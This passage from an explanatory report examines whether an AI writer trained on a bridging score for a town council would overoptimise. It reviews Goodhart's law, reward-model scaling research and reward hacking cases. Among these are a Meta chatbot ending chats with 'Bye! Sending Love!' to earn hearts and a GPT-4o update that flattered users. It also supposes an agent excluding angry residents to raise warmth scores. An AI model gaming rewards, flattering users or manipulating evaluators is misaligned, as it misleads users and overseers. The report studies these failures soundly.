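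The most careful comparison of AI and human notes comes from an independent AI note writer that Li and Bakker ran from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was worthwhile and, if so, wrote it. The system wrote no note for more than a third of posts. Li and Bakker gave the models instructions and did not train them on the bridging score, but they used X's classifier to screen out notes that seemed unlikely to succeed. Their results therefore show how well an ordinary model can win approval from people who usually disagree, but not what happens when a model is trained hard to win it.

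The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The AI notes received a higher share of "helpful" ratings than the human notes from every camp.

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

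*Average share of helpful ratings per note.*

The advantage varied more by political leaning than the table suggests. In a model that allowed for differences between individual raters and notes, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the other comparisons, a small but real lead.

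Despite their better ratings, only 13.07% of AI notes were shown publicly, compared with 18.02% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mostly to timing. Human volunteers can write about a post as soon as they see it, but an AI writer has to wait until enough users flag it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note appeared. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received only 22.

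A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score even if people like it just as much. To see why, suppose everyone rates a note 0.8 when the overall mean is 0.4, so that the intercept should be 0.4. The algorithm chooses the intercept i that minimises the squared errors for all n ratings plus a penalty for a large intercept:

n × (0.4 − i)² + λ × i²

The solution is i = 0.4 × n/(n + λ). With λ set to 5 for illustration, a note with 22 ratings scores 0.33 and a note with 51 ratings scores 0.36. If the threshold were 0.35, X would display only the note with more ratings. This pull towards zero, called shrinkage, stops a note from succeeding just because a few early raters liked it, but it also disadvantages notes that arrive late.

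The gap in public display narrows or disappears when Li and Bakker compare notes that had similar opportunities.

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

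The comparisons by number of ratings aren't entirely fair, because a displayed note probably attracts more ratings. Matching notes by time avoids this problem but leaves only 405 notes, too few to rule out that AI notes are about eight percentage points less likely to be displayed.

Li and Bakker also recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher than human notes, by 0.019, but the number that would have earned public display did not differ significantly. This AI writer seems to have been about as good as human volunteers at earning public display and slightly better at earning individual approval.

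R Street Institute's analysis of all AI writers over seven months found a much larger apparent advantage, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but it compared notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while human volunteers can write about any post, including obscure ones that few people will ever rate.

### Accuracy, approval and better relations

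Suppose the council trained a writer on the bridging score and its drafts began to score very highly. The high scores might mean that the drafts were accurate, that both camps approved of them, or that relations between the camps were improving, but the evidence for each of these is very different.

The score most directly measures approval across camps, and Li and Bakker's ratings show that AI notes can earn that approval. But the raters are volunteers, who may not represent everyone in their camp. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives careful and careless raters equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality.

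Organised campaigns can also change the result. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use. The note earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The influencer behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost that status after about a day.

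There is some good evidence that displayed notes are accurate. A 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But vaccines are a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, and the study was done before X allowed AI to write notes. A link between raters' approval and accuracy that holds for volunteers' notes may weaken once a system searches thousands of drafts for whatever raters approve of.

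One concern from Li and Bakker's data is that AI notes seem to owe their better ratings more to sourcing and tone than to fewer perceived errors. Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings. They praised AI notes for good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and criticised them as argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%), but tagged them as incorrect about as often (24% against 23%). The AI notes' sources came from more reliable outlets on average, but a note can still misreport what a reliable outlet said. The study didn't independently check whether the notes were true.

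Accurate notes can also fail to win approval. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement disputed the claims, and people and AI systems wrote notes, but none passed the rating process. DiResta concludes that even well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects often never appear. A writer trained on the score would learn that such corrections earn little reward. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that on Instagram, which has a similar programme, notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Lack of agreement may be only one of the reasons for the low coverage.

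The evidence on relations between camps is the weakest. Miller and colleagues cite two studies of how notes affect sharing. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Less misinformation might reduce hostility, but neither figure measures how people feel about the other side.

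A note that both camps accept could even make relations worse. Suppose it corrects a parents' leaflet that exaggerated the number of accidents on the high street. Parents might accept the correction and rate the note as helpful, while shopkeepers might trust parents less after reading it.

The closest test of bridging comes from an experiment by Stray and colleagues, in which one method showed people posts likely to appeal to both parties. That method had no significant effect on polarisation by itself. Even a clear effect would have been hard to attribute to bridging, because participants also saw fewer of their usual political posts.

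## Goodhart's law and the limits of optimisation

Li and Bakker's AI writer received good ratings from people who usually disagree, but nobody had trained it to maximise those ratings. A system that searches hard enough for a high score will eventually find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. How soon this happens, and how much optimising for the score helps before then, depend on the errors in the score and how hard the system searches.

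The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Campbell's law, which may be older, applies a similar idea to social indicators. The more people base decisions on such an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the social process it is meant to monitor.

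### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. These often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise that raises it. For example, if the few residents who compared one draft happened to be in a generous mood, its score will be too high and it will be more likely to win. The winning draft is probably good, but not as good as its score suggests.

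Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those from which people learned the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Among the drafts that residents have read, those that acknowledge more of the other camp's worries may do better. A reward model could learn that more acknowledgement is always better, and give its highest score to a four-page draft that acknowledges 30 worries and nobody will finish. The learned rule is too simple in this example, but in other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for an instrument to measure and its readings come out too low.

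Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Drafts that quote residents may do better because their writers had talked to people on both sides. If a language model adds quotations to a draft, the score rises without anyone having had those conversations.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals react to the measure. If shopkeepers learn that labels will decide the opening statement, they can agree to mark down every draft that mentions road accidents. Rewards can also create the problem they are meant to solve. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A council that paid community groups for every dispute they settled might cause more disputes.

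The AI system can be the adversary too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered their language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that models sometimes learn to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate.

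### When the error is only noise

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to calculate. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error that averages zero, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues give the true value one should expect for a draft with a given score:

expected true value = average + (score − average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the error varies as much as the true value, half of the apparent gain is real, so a draft that scores 2 points above average has an expected true value 1 point above average. If the error has a quarter of the true value's variance, 80% of the apparent gain is real.

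The same calculation works for best-of-n selection. The largest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best-scoring of 16 drafts would improve quality by that much if the scores were perfect, but by only 1.25 standard deviations if they contained equal amounts of signal and noise.

Selecting more strongly for high scores still helps here, because the fraction stays the same however high the score. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make the true reward fall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since one can use Bayes' rule to adjust each score towards the average. This gives the council a more accurate forecast, but it changes which draft scores highest only if some scores are noisier than others.

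### Rare drafts with the wrong scores

The true reward can fall when a few unusual outputs have scores that are too high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. In a version adapted to the town, a language model writes a fair draft 49% of the time, a dull one 49% of the time, and one that mostly praises its readers 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score weights quality at 60% and a superficial feature, which the flattering draft has a lot of, at 40%, so the three drafts score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

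The worst draft has the highest score, so best-of-n selection picks it more often as n grows. This happens even though this score has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality across the language model's ordinary output, which most people would consider excellent for a proxy.

| Drafts generated | Average score of the winner | Chance that the flattering draft wins | Average true quality of the winner |
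|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 87% | 0.47 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts mostly replaces dull drafts with fair ones. With more drafts to choose from, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. A council that tested the reward model on ordinary drafts would have had little warning, because only one draft in 50 was of the kind that causes this problem.

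Wang and colleagues attribute this to compressing many human aims into a single number. A draft that explains the delivery problem and one that flatters its readers can get almost the same score for different reasons, and flattery is usually easier to write.

### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a reward model's scores can be wrong by enormous amounts. The outcome depends on whether the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Stock-market returns have heavy tails, unlike bell curves.

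If the chance of a scoring error larger than t is 1/t³, errors above 1,000 occur in one draft in a billion and average 1,500. Training the policy to write such drafts 1% of the time, with its behaviour otherwise unchanged, raises the average score by about 15, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15. The policy could instead write drafts with errors above a million, which occur naturally in one draft in a billion billion. If it wrote them once in 100,000 times, the average score would again rise by about 15, but the divergence would be just 0.0003.

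This change would barely increase a KL penalty. At least 99% of the drafts are unchanged, so the town is no better off. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any heavy-tailed error, for any target score and any divergence limit above zero. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", where "catastrophic" means only that the true reward is no higher than it would be without optimisation. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average score by at most 0.02.

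Rejecting every draft that scores below some threshold has the same weakness. A very high score could come from an excellent draft that the reward model modestly overrates, or from an ordinary draft that it hugely overrates. If the scoring errors have much heavier tails than quality and are independent of it, the second case becomes overwhelmingly likely as the threshold rises, and the average quality of the accepted drafts falls back to that of ordinary drafts. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation can keep improving the drafts.

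*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the error, the gap between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful.

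A training run in *Better Call Reward* (2026) illustrates useless optimisation, although the researchers built the proxy from surface features of legal writing such as length, citations and jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero and averaged 0.03 in the second half of training.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot, and the scores mostly looked like bell curves. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from the original chatbot, with an average gain of only 0.03. These results suggest that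 catastrophic Goodhart was not a realistic danger for those models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the models are small by current standards.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough to make optimisation safe, because real errors are rarely independent of quality. Suppose residents agree about excellent and terrible drafts, so those get accurate scores, but disagree widely about middling ones, so those get noisy scores. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will go to middling drafts that were overrated by chance. Kwa and colleagues use a mathematical version of this example to show that unbiased, light-tailed errors can still limit the quality that optimisation achieves.

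Best-of-n selection gives some protection against extremely rare errors. Choosing from n drafts multiplies any draft's probability by at most n, so a draft that appears once in a billion will appear at most 16 times in a billion under best-of-16. Training has no such limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that best-of-n keeps the average score bounded for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, and that using a stricter measure of divergence can do the same for training.

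### Could a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is safe no matter how a system optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. Leaving something out of the reward can therefore be safe, but only if what is left out isn't worth more in total than what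 is rewarded.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model writes different drafts with different probabilities, which makes unhackable proxies much harder to find. Let A be the best possible draft and C the worst, and suppose the true reward and the proxy agree about both. By the true reward, always writing draft B is as good as writing A 60% of the time and C otherwise. By the proxy, it is as good as writing A 80% of the time and C otherwise. A policy that writes A 70% of the time and C 30% therefore has a higher true reward than always writing B but a lower proxy reward, so training on the proxy could replace it with a policy that always writes B.

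To rule this out, the proxy and the true reward must agree on the exact percentage for every draft, in which case they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. If a system can choose from all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. The same is true if the system can choose only from policies that are close to the best.

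Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful, imperfect and unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one of the theorem's conditions. But a reward model trained on residents' labels is not guaranteed to be such a proxy.

These results are easy to overstate because they don't show how much harm to expect. A proxy is hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny and no training run would ever go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that developers had usually managed to avoid hacking in practice. But the theorem does mean that the council can't make its reward model completely safe by collecting labels more carefully, unless the model ends up exactly right.

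*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which the harm would be severe. It considers systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, in a world where most possible outcomes are far worse than the present. A system that acts at random does little damage because it lacks the skill to change much. A highly capable system pursuing a slightly wrong objective can bring about an extreme outcome, probably a bad one. To prevent this, its designers would have to supply more information about what they want than is practical. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount instead avoids the catastrophe and still produces benefits.

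An AI that writes half-page statements has little power to cause such an outcome. The argument would matter more if the council rewarded an AI agent for the warmth that residents report after the meeting and let the agent decide how to increase it. The agent might find that the easiest way is to keep angry people from attending.

### How the curves rise and fall

To measure overoptimisation, researchers have to know the true reward at every stage, and asking people thousands of times is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

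In both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. The researchers described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: true gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes how fast the true reward improves at first, and b describes how fast errors in the proxy undo that improvement. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute b to extremal Goodhart. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that the formula was more than a convenient fit.

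If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gain is largest at d = a/(2b) = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. To relate these values to a number of drafts, we can use the upper limit from Beirami and colleagues, log n − (n−1)/n, as the divergence. For 16 drafts, this limit is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms.

| Drafts generated | KL divergence (nats) | d | True gain if a = 1 and b = 0.25 |
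|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Choosing from 16 drafts is therefore very mild optimisation. On this curve, it gives 90% of the largest possible gain and stops well before the peak. But the peak's position depends on the reward model. In the example with the flattering draft, quality was already falling at 16 drafts, so the council can't assume that 16 is safe for every reward model.

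With the same a and b, the reinforcement-learning formula would peak at d = 20 and the gain would end at d = 55. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because Gao and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for each method and found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence to achieve the same improvement. When they compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A divergence that is safe for one method may be too large or needlessly small for another.

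Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its true reward fell. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than the one with 1.2 billion, because it performed better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

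They also calculated what would happen if developers divided reinforcement learning into k stages and trained a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage. If a and b stayed the same, the gain at distance d would increase by b × d × log k, and the gain would peak at k times the distance. They didn't test this, and the calculation must fail for large k, since stages can't be infinitely short.

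The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as divergence increased, much as with reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them better than a simple quadratic curve did.

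Researchers have also seen a version of this effect with human labels. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This test can detect errors caused by a limited sample of labels, but not mistakes that people make consistently, because those are in both halves.

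### How much more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of adding labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. In their model, the average true reward can't rise by more than:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers, so it measures how much there is to gain by choosing well. K is the largest allowed KL divergence from the starting policy. M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. If the council had 2,000 comparisons from many local disputes, and half of possible drafts were suitable for the high street, pM would be 1,000.

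The formula takes the smaller of two limits, one from the divergence and one from the labels. The divergence limit assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve. A standard inequality then shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). Even with a perfect reward model, the gain couldn't exceed this limit unless the policy moved further.

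The number of drafts compared sets the other limit. M comparisons can include at most 2M different drafts, and on average at most 2pM of them will suit the request. The labels contain no information about any other draft, so the expected quality of those drafts is average. The system can therefore at best find the best of about 2pM drafts. The largest of that many draws from a bell curve grows slowly, roughly as σ√(2 log(2pM)). The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average draft instead.

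If the divergence limit is high enough not to matter, the ceiling is 3.90σ when pM is 1,000. Ten times as many labels would raise it to 4.45σ, only 14% higher, and another tenfold increase would raise it to 4.94σ.

The formula also gives an estimate of how far to optimise. Divergence beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the ceiling and makes the system more likely to exploit errors in the proxy. When pM is 1,000, this limit is 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 5,400 drafts. Best-of-16 is far below it, at 1.84 nats. More labels can't raise its ceiling of 1.92σ, but they would help the council's reward model get closer to it.

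Aouad and colleagues also construct methods that come within a constant factor of the upper bound, so the slow growth isn't just the result of a loose bound. But they assume that a label carries no information about drafts nobody has compared. Real reward models can generalise to new drafts, which might allow faster improvement.

The researchers therefore tested the formula on real language models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 requests, had the gold model label pairs of answers, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached across the different numbers of answers.

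For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line. The √(log M) curve also fit well with the larger proxies, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's real preference. It fit well even though the gold scores didn't follow a perfect bell curve.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for sharply diminishing returns. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fit almost as well as the square root (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. The researchers also selected from existing answers, or reweighted them to imitate an ideally trained policy, instead of training one, so the experiment can't show what answers training would produce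 outside that set.

### The missing gold model

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the "true" reward is itself a reward model. This allows precise measurement but removes most of the difficulties that matter for a social objective. Shopkeepers and parents can disagree about an answer, but the gold model gives it a single score. The gold model's labels also come directly from the reward that the researchers want to increase, whereas residents label answers according to what they like to read. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between labels and what people intend. They also warn that the gold and proxy models may resemble each other, in which case the experiments could understate overoptimisation.

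The researchers could see when the gold score began to fall, but the council would see only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks. To find that peak, the council would need to know how each draft affects relations between the camps, and nobody has a gold model of cohesion that could measure this.

Building a reward model from surveys would take millions of respondents. By the earlier calculation, detecting a two-point difference in warmth between two statements takes about 4,900 residents. Gao and colleagues' reward models began to do better than chance at about 2,000 comparisons. Labelling that many pairs of drafts by survey would take 9.8 million people, or about 3.5 million if everyone also answered the same question beforehand.

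If the council can't measure the outcome for so many drafts, it has to rely on the link between what residents like and what improves relations. Suppose both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3. A draft that is 3.90 standard deviations better by residents' own judgement would then be, on average, 1.17 standard deviations better for relations. Ten times as many labels would raise this gain to 1.34 at most. Asking a better question that raised the correlation to 0.4 would increase the gain to 1.56 without more labels. But if the correlation were slightly negative, choosing the drafts residents liked most would make relations worse, and the council couldn't tell from the labels alone.

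## Reward hacking when the reward is a social reaction

Several companies have trained models or ranked content to win people's reactions. Their experience is the closest the council has to a trial run, although most wanted to please individual users and had no particular aim of influencing relations between groups.

### Hearts for a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, based on work on Meta's AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. That is only a correlation, and someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot will probably both give more hearts and come back.

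The team trained a reward model on a million conversations, 100,000 of them with a heart, to estimate the chance that a message would receive one. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, including useful answers that busy readers closed without reacting. The reward model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. However, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down.

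Next, the team checked the score against ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained directly to earn hearts. They averaged each version's score over 10,000 fixed prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between that average and the change in hearts when real users tried the version. Han and colleagues concluded that the score could help screen new versions before release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

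The researchers then started from a model with 70 billion parameters and repeatedly generated four answers, training the model on the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They trained three versions with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), changing only the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

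| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per 1,000 messages | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in the helpfulness score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 implies that the original version's answer would win about 56% of comparisons on helpfulness, if the gap were the same for every prompt.

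The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, the chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in reply after reply. The researchers recorded no visible hacking at the lower weight, but the use of "bye" nearly tripled there too, and in one sample reply that version answered a greeting with a farewell.

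People often send a heart as they leave a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because a pleasant chat leads people to say goodbye and send a heart, but a chatbot doesn't make the chat pleasant by ending it.

The team found the goodbyes by reading conversations, which they say doesn't scale. The goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If the extra ones were also twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is much harder to say whether the warmer tone was an improvement or a less obvious hack, because someone looking for help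 with a relationship may well love a reply that does them no good.

### Why a correlation of 0.95 gave no protection

The ten versions used to calculate the correlation differed in many ways, but presumably none said goodbye at every turn. A correlation can reveal an error in the score only if the versions being compared differ in the feature the score gets wrong.

Suppose a score gives a chatbot one point for each percentage point of its messages that are warm and ten points for each percentage point that contain a needless goodbye. Users send hearts only for warmth. Across ten ordinary chatbots, 20% to 60% of messages are warm and 0.1% to 0.2% contain a needless goodbye. Warmth then adds 20 to 60 points to each total and goodbyes add 1 to 2, so the score's correlation with hearts is above 0.99. If training raised needless goodbyes to 5%, the score would rise by almost 50 points, more than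 the 40-point gap between the coldest and warmest chatbots, but users would send no more hearts.

The 0.95 correlation also describes averages over thousands of messages, in which errors on single messages largely cancel out. Training selects single messages, and the reward model was right only 85% of the time when comparing a message that had a heart with one that didn't. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only ten versions, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

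The council would therefore have to retest its reward model on drafts from the trained system. Meta did this with live users, and the score still predicted hearts fairly well. The score had risen by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The problem was mostly with what hearts measure.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mixture of rewards, and that for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

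OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new reward can weaken the others even if their own weights stay the same, because it reduces their share of the total. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to 54% when hearts were added with a weight of 0.3. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and a different use of the chatbot's memory, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

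Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started to restore the old version on Monday.

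The A/B test tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures are closely related to the reward that OpenAI had just added, so a good result mainly confirmed that the training had worked. A council would be making the same kind of check if it trained a writer on residents' ratings and then asked residents to rate the writer's drafts. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

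### A flawed score or the wrong label

People use "reward hacking" for two problems that need different fixes. In the first, a system finds outputs that the reward model overrates, and people wouldn't give those outputs the label if asked. In the second, people would give the label, but it was a bad guide to what the designers wanted. Developers can usually tell which has happened by asking new people to label the optimised outputs. If the score has risen and the labels haven't, the reward model is wrong, and labels on the new outputs should help correct it. If both have risen and the outcome is still bad, a more accurate reward model will make the system optimise for the wrong thing more efficiently.

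By this test, Meta's chatbot mostly achieved what its label measured, since heart reactions did increase. The goodbyes to someone typing gibberish are probably an exception, since that person is unlikely to have tapped a heart each time. The GPT-4o update also seems to have achieved what its label measured. The people who tried it approved, and a better predictor of thumbs ratings would have led to the same kind of answer sooner.

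In a mathematical analysis, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace the growth of sycophancy during training to bias in the human preference data. Whether a model becomes more or less likely to endorse a user's belief depends on the covariance between endorsement and reward across the answers it already writes. If the answers that endorse the belief score higher on average, training makes endorsement more common. This can happen even if the reward model predicts people's preferences accurately.

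An older case could belong in either category. While the researcher Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment trained on human judgements. Whatever story the model had to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model usually reached the wedding by a sensible route, but at least once it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The pattern was obvious without a statistical test, although the prompts all came from a collection of fiction.

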